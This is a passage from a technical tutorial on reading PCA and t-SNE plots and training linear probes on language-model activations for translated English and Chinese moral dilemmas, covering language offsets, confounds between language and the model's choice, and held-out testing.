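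Suppose the English and Chinese dilemmas form two separate clusters in a t-SNE plot. We can reasonably suspect that most English activations have other English activations as their nearest neighbours, and we can check this by counting neighbours in the full activation space. The plot is not good evidence that the two languages are far apart in that space, or that the activations depend more on language than on the moral choice.

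An empty gap doesn't show that there are no intermediate cases either. In a plot of human genomes discussed by De Bodt and colleagues, the child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster, although the child is genetically in between. Similarly, a dilemma where the model gave the options similar probabilities could appear deep inside a cluster of dilemmas where it strongly favored one option.

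De Bodt and colleagues compare these plots to microscopes because they can reveal patterns nobody was looking for. They recommend using the plots to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

### Distances between clusters

The theorems above concern how far apart clusters are compared with the spread inside them. t-SNE also has trouble preserving how one gap compares with another. Suppose one pair of clusters is 10 bandwidths apart and another pair is 50 bandwidths apart. The height of the bell curve is $e^{-50}$, or about 2 × 10⁻²², at the first distance and $e^{-1250}$ at the second. Both are practically zero, so t-SNE has almost no information about which pair is further apart.

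In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested whether t-SNE preserves the distances between clusters. They used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the plot showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well. The right perplexity depends on cluster size, but each plot uses only one perplexity, and a real dataset may have clusters of many sizes.

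The same problem appears in real data from 23,800 mouse brain cells. PCA clearly separated the cells into three major classes, two of neurons and one of non-neuronal cells. According to de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE showed about a dozen separate families but not which families belonged to the same class. Suppose a t-SNE plot of dilemmas had one cluster for each type of preference, with the age cluster next to the fitness cluster. It would be risky to conclude from this that the model treats age as more similar to fitness than to gender.

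### Cluster size

The area of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor measure of how much the activations in it vary. Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to plot two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size in the plot.

This follows from how t-SNE sets the bandwidths. Suppose a cluster is so isolated that its points have practically no affinity to anything outside it. If we make the cluster ten times as wide, each bandwidth also grows tenfold, and the affinities inside the cluster don't change. t-SNE therefore draws the tight cluster and the loose one the same way.

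If the Chinese dilemmas covered a smaller area of the plot than the English ones, we couldn't conclude that the model represents Chinese dilemmas in less varied ways. To test that, we would compare the average distance between the original activations within each language. Some newer methods try to show such differences in spread in the plot. *DR-SNE* (2026), for example, penalizes mismatches between the relative crowding around each point in the plot and in the data.

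Unequal spread can also create misleading shapes. Wattenberg and colleagues generated two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the plot correctly showed the tight group inside the loose one, but greatly enlarged. At a perplexity of 50, the loose group became a ring. The ring appears because the outer points are all about equally far from the inner group, but a reader could easily mistake it for a meaningful sequence or cycle.

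### Clusters and gaps that don't exist

At low perplexity, t-SNE can produce clusters from pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the plot appeared to show distinct clusters, because each point was attracted to only a couple of others, so small chance groupings pulled together and were pushed away from the rest. With a perplexity of 30, the same points spread evenly over the page, which is a fair picture because they are all roughly equally far apart in the original space.

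One simple check is to generate random points with the same number of rows and columns as the real data and plot them with the same t-SNE settings. If the random points also form clumps, similar clumps in the real plot are weak evidence of groups in the activations. A stricter version gives the random points the same variance along each principal component as the activations, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

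t-SNE can also cut a continuous shape into pieces. In the same set of experiments, the points formed a knotted but unbroken loop in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two of five runs drew a circle, and the other three each broke the loop in a different way. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotations and reflections. A gap that moves or disappears when only the seed changes is probably an artefact. But a gap that appears in every run could still be one, because the impostors produce the same clusters on every run too.

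### Real clusters that vanish

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, looked for cases where t-SNE fails to show clusters that exist in the data. They collected five datasets, ranging from 58,000 measurements with 9 numbers each to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In each, high similarities were much more common within clusters than between them. The researchers ran t-SNE for up to 10,000 steps, ten times the default, and no major clusters appeared in any of the plots. Three of the plots looked like a single diamond of many small fragments.

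On the three smallest datasets, the researchers tried perplexities from 10 to 150, different shapes for the heavy tail, and two other optimisation algorithms, but the clusters stayed hidden. The new algorithms mostly found layouts with a lower divergence, which are better by t-SNE's own standard. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its layouts had a higher divergence. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the clusters will be visible.

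The two proofs that t-SNE reveals clusters don't apply to these data. None of the datasets that Yang and colleagues checked met the conditions of either proof. Even the 10,000 handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as their example didn't meet their condition. t-SNE still displays those digits well, so a plot can work when the data don't meet a proof's conditions, but the proof then gives no assurance that it will.

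All five datasets are far larger than any likely collection of moral dilemmas, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 uses only a tiny part of a large cluster at a time. The same failure may therefore be less common with 400 points, but the experiment with one added point shows that clusters can disappear from a plot of that size too.

If a t-SNE plot doesn't show the clusters we expected, we can check the affinities that t-SNE computes before it places any dots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes two measures for checking them. Precision is the share of a point's affinity that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of points with the same label that count as its neighbours. If both are high but the plot shows no clusters, the problem is in the layout. If precision is low, the labels don't match the neighbourhoods, at least at that perplexity, and we can't expect any layout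 based on those affinities to separate the labels. In the synthetic example, precision is very high for language but barely above chance for choice, so orange and blue are already mixed in the affinities.

### The limits of two dimensions

Some of these errors would remain even with a perfect algorithm. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours close and all other points further away. They treat the data as a network with a line between every pair of neighbours. In the strictest version, the plot must have a single radius $r$ such that neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $r$ apart. The plot may distort everything else.

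Two dimensions are often too few even for this. A dilemma can be a neighbour of six others, no two of which are neighbours of each other. A plot that shows this must place all six dots within a distance $r$ of the central dot but more than $r$ from each other. Seen from the centre, any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart, and a full circle has room for only five such dots. High-dimensional spaces have far more room. In the 2,000-dimensional experiment, the average point was the nearest neighbour of practically all 400 others, even though they were far from one another.

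Snoeck and colleagues proved that for nearly all networks of $n$ points, the required number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. This holds in any space with a notion of distance, even if neighbours and non-neighbours may overlap to some extent. Most networks in which each point has only a few neighbours need nearly as many dimensions. Networks with clear clusters also typically need a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$.

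These results describe how the number of dimensions needed grows, but they aren't very informative for small datasets. With no overlap allowed, the general bound rules out a two-dimensional plot only above about a million points. A 1989 result cited in the same work is much stronger for ordinary Euclidean space. For all but a fraction $1/n$ of networks with $n$ points, where $n$ is at least 37, recovering the neighbours exactly takes at least $n/15$ dimensions, or 27 for 400 points.

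But "nearly all networks" mostly means random ones, in which about half of all pairs are neighbours. Activations are more orderly, since two neighbours of the same dilemma are often neighbours of each other. So a plot of 400 dilemmas may preserve more of the neighbourhoods than the figure of 27 suggests, though readers can't tell how many by looking at the plot.

### How researchers in four fields read projections

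Researchers often use projections for exactly the comparisons that t-SNE handles badly. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cited a projection method. They then selected 71 papers for close reading, 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. They recorded what the researchers used the plots for, and one paper could have several uses:

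| Use of the plot | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing several clusters | 46 (65%) |
| Giving a meaning to regions, axes or quadrants | 34 (48%) |
| Relating positions to another variable, often shown by colour | 29 (41%) |
| Describing one cluster | 23 (32%) |
| Describing one point | 9 (13%) |
| Comparing individual points | 8 (11%) |
| Finding outliers | 5 (7%) |

These numbers don't measure how many papers contain mistakes. Most of the 71 used PCA, where distances and axes have a meaning and comparing clusters can be legitimate. Cashman, Keller and colleagues describe misreadings as common, such as interpreting distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them, but they don't say how many papers contained one. The sample is also small and includes only papers with more than five citations.

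One of the business papers compared biofuels burned at different temperatures and concluded from a PCA plot that the type of fuel made more difference than the temperature, because the clusters for different fuels were further apart. Comparing the gap between languages with the gap between moral choices relies on the same reasoning. With PCA, the conclusion holds for the two directions in the plot but may not hold in the full space. With t-SNE, it doesn't follow even for the directions in the plot, because the axes have no fixed meaning.

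Many researchers also treated visible separation as an informal test. In a physics paper about an electronic sensor for honey, researchers took separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that the sensor could identify which flowers the honey came from. The same test can miss real differences. In a chemistry paper, PCA did not clearly separate three species of turmeric, but a method that used the species labels did. Cashman, Keller and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data instead, since any projection loses information.

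Published warnings seem to have had little effect. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics and found a similar pattern of misuse when they counted only those published after the 2016 guide by Wattenberg and colleagues. They also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use projections. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

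## Colouring the points by choice and by language

PCA and t-SNE place the dots without using labels. If dots coloured orange for one choice and blue for the other end up in different parts of a plot, their positions carry some information about the model's choices, because randomly assigned colours would rarely separate this way. But any feature that tends to accompany a choice can produce the same pattern, and among translated dilemmas the strongest such feature is often language.

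### What matching colours are evidence for

Suppose half the dots in a t-SNE plot are orange, and one cluster has 40 dots, all orange. If a coin flip decided each dot's colour, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion. But the 40 prompts might be ten near-copies each of only four dilemmas, with the model treating the copies alike. The chance would then be one in 16, and in a plot with a dozen such clusters, at least one would be all orange more often than not.

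Even if the colours separate more than chance would explain, the cause may be the type of dilemma. The six types in MultiTP use different words, so a projection may well group the dilemmas by type. If the model spares the humans in 95% of the species dilemmas but the fit people in only 30% of the fitness dilemmas, one cluster will be mostly orange and another mostly blue. The plot would look the same if the activations contained nothing about the choice beyond the type of dilemma. To check, we can plot one type at a time and see whether the colours still separate.

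Matching colours are much weaker evidence if the projection was fitted using the labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another common projection, finds directions that separate the labelled groups. With 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, it can nearly always separate them perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip.

### What mixed colours mean

Mixed colours show only that the choice explains little of the variation in the plot. In the synthetic example with two languages, the colours mix in the PCA plot even though the activations identify the choice 96% of the time. The choice might also be easier to see at another layer or token position.

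A plot with mixed colours can still be useful if we label the clusters themselves. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* does this for its dataset with six classes, and labels from a clustering algorithm match the plot better than the original classes do. With dilemmas, we could read the prompts in each cluster and look for what they have in common.

### Language offsets

A language offset is the difference between a model's average activations on the same scenarios in two languages. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied such differences in XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they recorded 262,000 activations of 768 numbers each and found the directions along which the activations varied most.

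The languages differed mainly in their averages. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, the clouds of points were similar in shape and orientation. In layers 6 to 11 of the model's 12, the typical mismatch between two languages was equivalent to rotating a cloud by less than five degrees, or to stretching and shrinking its axes by a factor of less than 1.6. When the researchers moved activations to another language's average and restricted them to that language's main directions, the share of predicted tokens from that language rose from 10% to 47%. The texts were web pages, not translations of one another, so differences in topic may account for part of the differences in averages.

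Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, avoided that problem by translating 4,146 image descriptions from English into ten languages. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the averages over 45 pairs of languages for one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

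| Activations compared | Original | After subtracting each language's average |
|---|---|---|
| A description and its translation | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Two unrelated descriptions in different languages | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The fall to zero in the second row is mostly automatic, because activations point in all directions when their average is zero. The 0.69 is more informative, since it means that the activations for a description and its translation still point in similar directions after the offset is subtracted. Even before the subtraction, the activation closest to a description's, among all the descriptions in another language, was that of its correct translation 97.7% of the time.

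The points for two languages can therefore have nearly the same arrangement but sit in different places. A plot coloured by language would show them as separate clusters, even if each dilemma had the same relative position in both.

The offset can account for nearly all the distance between two languages. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) uses PCA to plot Qwen2.5-7B's activations on 260 English sentences and their Hindi translations, and the two languages form clearly separate clusters. The mean English and mean Hindi activations were 5.45 apart, while individual English and Hindi activations were 5.50 apart on average. If both figures refer to the full space, the offset makes up about 98% of the squared distance. In the synthetic example it makes up less than 5%, yet PCA shows separate clusters in both cases. An intervention designed to align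 the languages reduced the two distances to 2.53 and 2.54, but the offset still made up nearly all of the remaining distance.

### Whether the model uses the language direction

A direction that separates two languages may or may not affect what the model writes. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on last-token activations from at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs and kept 150 components. The language component was the one with the largest effect size, measured by Cohen's $d$:

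$$d=\frac{\text{average score in language A}-\text{average score in language B}}{\text{standard deviation within a language}}$$

In the synthetic example, $d$ is 20 along the language direction and 3.4 along the choice direction. Picking the largest of 150 values favours components that score high by chance, but this hardly matters with so many sentences. It would matter more if we used the same method to look for a choice component among 400 dilemmas, where the best of 150 unrelated components would have a $d$ of about 0.3.

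Srivastav then pushed activations along the language component while the model was writing. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a strong push at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts from almost nothing to 99%. An equally large push in a random direction raised it to only 3%. The method also worked in both directions in four larger models from different families, though the most effective layers differed.

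Removing the component had much less effect than adding to it. After removal at an early or middle layer, Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts were still about 89% Chinese, the same as without any intervention. Only removal at the last layer reduced this share substantially, to 18%. Srivastav concludes that the component is part of a broader representation of language. Deleting one language direction before plotting may therefore leave other language differences in place.

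Zheng and colleagues changed the offset directly in InternVL3.5-14B by shifting activations in layers 14 to 27 towards the English average by about 0.3% of their length. The model then answered Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompts in English every time. A small shift in activations can have a large effect on the output, so the width of the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how much the difference between them matters.

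Changing the language a model reasons in doesn't necessarily change its answer. On 200 science questions, a moderate push made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time. It gave valid final answers to 174 of the questions and got 92.5% of those right, compared with 92.0% of all 200 without the push. The questions without valid answers may have been harder, so the comparison could favour the pushed model. Repeating the experiment with dilemmas would test whether the language direction affects the moral choice.

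It isn't always clear which language an activation belongs to. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, 2026) compared two kinds of measure on the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The geometric measure fits a Gaussian to each language's activations and finds which Gaussian best matches a new activation. The decoding measure applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and identifies the language of the resulting words.

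The decoding and geometric measures often disagreed. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, the decoding measure still gave English a large share for prompts in other languages, while the geometric measure already favoured the languages of the prompts. Correcting the decoding measure for each layer reduced the weight of English, so the result also depends on how the decoding is done. The researchers can't tell which measure is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. A plot is closer to the geometric measure. A dot in the middle of the Chinese cluster represents an activation similar to those of other Chinese prompts, but that activation might still decode into English words.

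### When choice and language are correlated

Models' moral judgments often vary with the language of the prompt. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages. They used one dataset of moral judgments collected from speakers of each language to score how well the models matched the majority. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. With differences this large, choice and language are probably correlated in many sets of dilemmas.

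Suppose that in the synthetic example, the model makes the orange choice in 80% of the English scenarios but only 20% of the Chinese ones:

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| English | 160 | 40 |
| Chinese | 40 | 160 |

Colouring the points by choice makes one of the two clusters in the PCA plot mostly orange and the other mostly blue. The clusters could look this way even if they reflect language rather than choice, because guessing orange for every English prompt and blue for every Chinese one would be right 80% of the time.

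The averages of the two choices are similarly misleading. English points are at +10 along the language direction and Chinese points are at −10, so the orange average is at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and the blue average is at −6. The averages are 12 apart along the language direction but only 3.4 apart along the choice direction. The line from the blue average to the orange one is therefore within 16 degrees of the language direction. If a researcher mistook this line for the choice direction and pushed activations along it, they might mainly change the language of the answer.

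If the choice had no effect on the activations, the 3.4 would fall to zero, but the 12 would remain and the plot would look almost the same.

An 80/20 split is an extreme case. If each language has the same number of prompts and half of all the choices are orange, the choice averages are $20r$ apart along the language direction, where $r$ is the difference between the two languages' orange shares. At 80% and 20%, $r$ is 0.6. This language part exceeds the choice part, which is 3.4, once the shares differ by more than 17 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that changing the language of the reasoning moved the rate of blame by about 7 percentage points on average, which would put the averages only 1.4 apart along the language direction. Individual models or types of dilemma could show much larger differences.

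Drawing the plot again, coloured by language, shows the problem. We can also shuffle the choice colours separately within each language, which preserves the 80/20 split. If the shuffled plots look as well sorted as the real one, language is enough to explain the pattern. Researchers who study brain scans use related checks. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests whether the scans predict drinking and whether sex and recruitment site predict it without the scans.

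### Subtracting the language averages

*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) lists three established ways to remove language from activations: subtracting each language's average, equalising the averages and variances across languages, and deleting a few directions associated with language. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a version of the third method that finds the strongest directions in each language's activations and subtracts each activation's component along them. In a set of dilemmas, some of these directions might also reflect the type of dilemma or the choice.

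Subtracting the averages is the simplest method, and it works well if the model makes each choice equally often in both languages. In the 80/20 example, it also removes part of the choice signal. The English average along the choice direction is 0.8 × 1.7 − 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.02, because most English points are orange, and the Chinese average is −1.02. Subtracting these changes the typical positions along the choice direction:

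| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English, orange | 1.70 | 0.68 |
| English, blue | −1.70 | −2.72 |
| Chinese, orange | 1.70 | 2.72 |
| Chinese, blue | −1.70 | −0.68 |

The subtraction shrinks the gap between the orange and blue averages along this direction from 3.4 to 2.18, a loss of 36%. It also creates a false difference between the English and Chinese orange points, which used to be in the same place and are now about 2 apart. In general, the subtraction removes a share $r^2$ of the signal. For the 7-point difference that Li and colleagues measured, the loss would be a harmless 0.5%, but if the model always chose orange in English and blue in Chinese, the whole signal would be lost.

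Geneticists have the same problem when they process samples in several batches. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) explains why subtracting each batch's average shrinks real differences between groups when the groups are spread unevenly over the batches. A common alternative is to estimate the batch difference only from samples in the same group. For our dilemmas, we would compare orange English points with orange Chinese ones and blue with blue, then subtract only that difference, which would preserve the full 3.4.

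But the estimated language difference contains noise, and subtracting it shifts all of a language's points together. Since most English points are orange, the shift looks like a difference between the choices. With our numbers, the 400 points provide only as much information about the choice as 256 points split evenly within each language. A later test that ignores the correction would still count all 400. Nygaard and colleagues show how serious this can be with data from a study comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. After a correction of this kind, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the two drugs, but only 11 did when the researchers instead included the batches in the statistical model. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation and inference* confirms that the balance between groups and batches matters greatly, and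 that the correction can make results look stronger or weaker than they are.

Methods for erasing concepts from activations face a similar trade-off. Avitan (2026) points out in *MANCE* that concepts are often correlated, so removing one risks damaging others. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method that hides one label from every linear classifier but leaves the activations' covariance with a second label unchanged. This method would suit our plot poorly. If we removed language and preserved the choice, the averages of the two languages would coincide, but the orange and blue averages would stay 12 apart along the language direction, so a difference caused by language would look like a difference between choices.

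Subtracting the averages also fails if the choice has a different direction in each language. Suppose orange is above blue in the English island and below it in the Chinese one, with equal numbers of each colour. Subtracting the averages puts one island on top of the other, and the colours mix completely. A linear classifier trained on both languages together couldn't find the choice either, because the orange and blue averages are the same. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a label is hidden from every linear classifier if and only if all its classes have the same average. A separate boundary for each language would still classify 96% of the points correctly.

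### Other ways to separate choice from language

**One plot per language** avoids the offset without subtracting anything across languages, but each plot has its own axes, so left in the English plot has no particular relation to left in the Chinese one. With PCA, we can compute the axes from the English points and place the centred Chinese points on them. The close match that Chang and colleagues found between centred languages suggests that this is often reasonable. Each plot also has only half as many points, so a weak choice signal is harder to find. For 200 points in the synthetic data, the detection threshold rises from 3.2 to 4.5.

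**Balancing the choices** means keeping equal numbers of orange and blue points within each language. In the 80/20 example, this leaves 40 of each colour per language, or 160 of the 400 points. Language then no longer predicts the choice, but the threshold rises to 5.1. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, because they include every case where the model went against its usual choice for the language but only a quarter of the others. Repeating the plot with different random selections shows how much the result depends on which points we keep.

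We could instead keep only the dilemmas on which the model makes the same choice in both languages. At most 80 of the 200 dilemmas can qualify, because the model chose orange only 40 times in Chinese and blue only 40 times in English. This also matches the dilemmas' content across the two languages, but it discards the dilemmas where the language may have changed the choice.

For those dilemmas, it helps to plot the **differences between matched translations** and colour them by whether the choice flipped. Subtracting each Chinese activation from its English counterpart largely cancels the content they share. In the synthetic example, a dilemma with the same choice in both languages leaves a difference of 20 along the language direction and only noise along the choice direction. If the choice flips from orange in English to blue in Chinese, the difference also includes 3.4 along the choice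 direction. Centring removes the language offset because it is the same for every dilemma.

This plot can show whether the activations change when the choice flips, but not how the model represents a choice that stays the same. Poor translations are a problem here too. Subtraction also doesn't always cancel shared features, as Farquhar and colleagues found with their random words, and if the noise in the two versions is independent, it doubles the noise variance.

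### Training on one language and testing on the other

If a classifier trained only on English activations can identify choices from Chinese ones, English wording alone can't explain its success. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on Llama 3.1. Another model wrote 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences about good and bad conduct in five moral areas, such as care and loyalty, which gave ten categories. A linear classifier using last-token activations from layer 17 picked the right category for 65.6% of the English sentences, compared with 10% for guessing. The best result for Chinese was about 63%.

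The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each category in each language and tested it on the other language. Violations of sanctity transferred well in both directions, but cheating, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly in both. For some categories, the direction mattered:

| Category | More accurate transfer | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal (violations of loyalty) | Chinese to English | 29 points |
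| Care | Chinese to English | 28 points |
| Sanctity | English to Chinese | 30 points |
| Respect for authority | English to Chinese | 22 points |

Hu and colleagues interpret these gaps as cultural. They suggest that the Chinese representation of care is broader than the English one because it includes Confucian *ren*, or benevolence. The successful transfers are good evidence that some moral information is shared between the languages. The gaps are much weaker evidence of cultural differences, because the English and Chinese sentences come from separate lists of moral words and aren't translations of each other. The lists also divide the categories differently. For example, refusing bribes counts as loyalty in the Chinese list but would count as fairness in the English scheme. Using translations of the same dilemmas would avoid this problem.

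A language offset can also make a classifier trained on one language fail on another. English points have nearly the same position along the language direction, so training on them barely constrains the weight a classifier gives that direction. Suppose the classifier in the synthetic example learns the right choice direction but also gives the language direction a tenth as much weight. It is still right on about 96% of English points. The Chinese points are 20 units away along the language direction, which lowers their scores by 2 and puts many orange points on the blue side. Accuracy on the Chinese points falls to about 69%, although both languages encode the choice in exactly the same way.

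Subtracting each language's average before testing restores the 96%, provided the choices are balanced. So a failed transfer is worth retesting with centred activations before concluding that the languages represent the choice differently. A successful transfer doesn't prove that the classifier detects the choice, since it might rely on another feature that translation preserves, such as which group is larger.

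### Drawing faults

Some misleading patterns come from the order in which the software draws the dots. Plotting programs usually follow the order of the table or draw one colour at a time, and later dots cover earlier ones. Suppose three dots overlap at each spot in a crowded region, and half of the dots, randomly mixed with the rest, are blue. If the program draws blue last, blue will be on top at about 87.5% of the spots, and the region will look mostly blue. Drawing the dots in random order fixes this bias. Small, partly transparent dots also help, and a separate panel for each colour shows the dots that other colours would cover.

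Many plots have an ellipse around each class, which makes the class look like a compact group with a boundary even if its points are scattered or form several clusters. Readers also need to know what the ellipse represents. With 200 points per class, an ellipse that covers 95% of the points is about 14 times wider than one that gives a 95% confidence region for the average. If two round classes have averages half a standard deviation apart, their confidence ellipses won't touch, but the best straight line between the classes would classify only about 60% of the points correctly.

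Leaving out refusals can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model answers 200 dilemmas in English, choosing the orange option in 100 and the blue option in 100. In Chinese it makes the same choices, except that it refuses 60 of the dilemmas where it chose blue in English. Without the refusals, the Chinese island has 100 orange dots and 40 blue ones, so it is 71% orange, compared with 50% for the English island. A reader would conclude that the model prefers the orange option more in Chinese, although it never switched from one option to the other. Giving refusals their own colour and listing the number of dots of each colour in the legend prevents this mistake.

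## Testing separability in the full activation space

To find out whether activations encode a model's choice, we can skip the projection and train a linear probe on all 4,096 numbers. For the matrix of 200 dilemmas in English and Chinese, the procedure is:

1. Divide the 200 scenarios at random into five groups of 40. Every version of a scenario goes into the same group, including translations, paraphrases and prompts with the options swapped.
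2. Train a probe on four of the groups to predict the choice label.
3. Predict the choices in the fifth group, then repeat until every group has been the test group once.
4. Calculate the balanced accuracy of the predictions and its uncertainty.
5. Do the same with word counts in place of activations, and again with shuffled labels.

The usual probe is logistic regression. It predicts orange when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive and blue when it is negative, and training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

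$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for orange and −1 for blue. The sum is small when the points are far on the correct side of the boundary. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the training would never settle, because a hyperplane can separate 400 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, and larger weights would then always lower the sum a little more.

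### Why separating the training points proves nothing

Suppose we want $w\cdot x_i+b$ to equal 1 for every orange point and −1 for every blue one. Each point gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $b$. If there are at most $d+1$ points and the equations are independent, a solution exists for any labelling, even a random one, and the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$ separates the two colours.

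The equations are independent if the points are in general position, which for three points in a plane means they aren't all on one line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a weak condition that common kinds of random data meet with probability 1. Activations could violate it if two prompts produced identical ones.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. For $n$ points in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

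$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

Cover's original formula is for hyperplanes through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains that allowing an offset $b$ is equivalent to adding one dimension. With an offset, the formula counts 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in a plane as separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those where opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

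With 4,096 dimensions, every labelling of 4,097 points is linearly separable, and so are exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points. So perfectly separating 400 training points is no evidence that the activations encode the choice.

Reducing the number of dimensions makes this kind of overfitting harder. The probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) use 16 principal components in place of the original 2,048 numbers for each of 784 questions. But in the synthetic example with two languages, this step would discard most of the information about the choice, because the leading components after the first are mostly noise.

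### What a probe finds in the synthetic data

PCA shows nothing about the choice in those 400 points, but a simple probe can detect it. The probe's direction $w$ is the difference between the average orange point and the average blue point, and its boundary is halfway between the two averages.

The true averages are 3.4 apart. Each estimated average comes from 200 points, so its noise has a variance of 1/200 per coordinate, and the noise in their difference has a variance of 1/100 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, this noise has a length of √40.96 = 6.4. The direction $w$ therefore combines a signal of length 3.4 with noise of length 6.4 at right angles to it, so its total length is √(3.4² + 6.4²) = 7.2.

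A new orange point is 1.7 units from the midpoint along the true direction, so its average score is 3.4 × 1.7 = 5.8. The point's own noise gives the score a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$, or 7.2. The average is thus 0.80 standard deviations above the boundary, and a normal distribution has 79% of its values above that point. The general formula, where $\Delta$ is the true distance between the averages and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, is

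$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+4d/n}}\right)$$

With 100 points the accuracy would be 67%, and with 2,000 it would be 90%. The limit is 96%, the accuracy of a probe that uses the true direction. The five-fold cross-validation in steps 1 to 3 trains each probe on only 320 of the 400 points, so the result would be about 77%.

A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the probe may have too few examples. With 400 points in a million dimensions, a probe would reach only 52% accuracy on the same classes. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that noise in the estimated averages can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

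### Axes fitted to the plotted points

Some figures plot activations along an axis chosen using the labels, such as the line between the average orange and the average blue activation. If the plotted activations were also used to choose the axis, the colours will separate even when they are assigned at random.

Suppose we assign the colours at random, with 100 English and 100 Chinese points in each colour. The difference between the two averages, $w$, is then pure noise with a length of 6.4. Each orange point makes up 1/200 of the orange average, so its dot product with $w$ includes 1/200 of the squared length of its own noise. That squared length is about 4,096, so it contributes 4,096/200 = 20.5. Dividing by the length of $w$ gives a position of 20.5/6.4 = 3.2 on the axis. The other points' noise adds a standard deviation of about 1.

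The orange dots are therefore on average 3.2 standard deviations to the right of zero, and the blue dots are 3.2 to the left. Usually at most one of the 400 dots is on the wrong side. In general, this distance is $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, so it grows with the number of dimensions $d$ and shrinks with the number of prompts $n$.

| Labels | Points that determined the axis | New points |
|---|---|---|
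| Real choices | ±3.6 | ±0.8 |
| Random colours | ±3.2 | 0 |

The two plots of the original points would look almost the same, but only the real choices give any separation on new points.

An axis can even put all the orange points at a single position and all the blue points at another. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling and notes that it is possible once the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of points. In our example, the two piles could be about 6 units apart even if the colours were random. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes a different kind of axis, which also puts new points into separate piles as the number of dimensions grows. To avoid showing a separation that comes only from fitting the axis, we can fit it to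 half of the scenarios and plot only the other half.

### Splitting by scenario

Held-out accuracy is informative only if the test prompts are really new. Suppose we label each dilemma by coin flip and give its English and Chinese versions the same label. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can predict the test label by matching their content, even though the labels follow no general rule.

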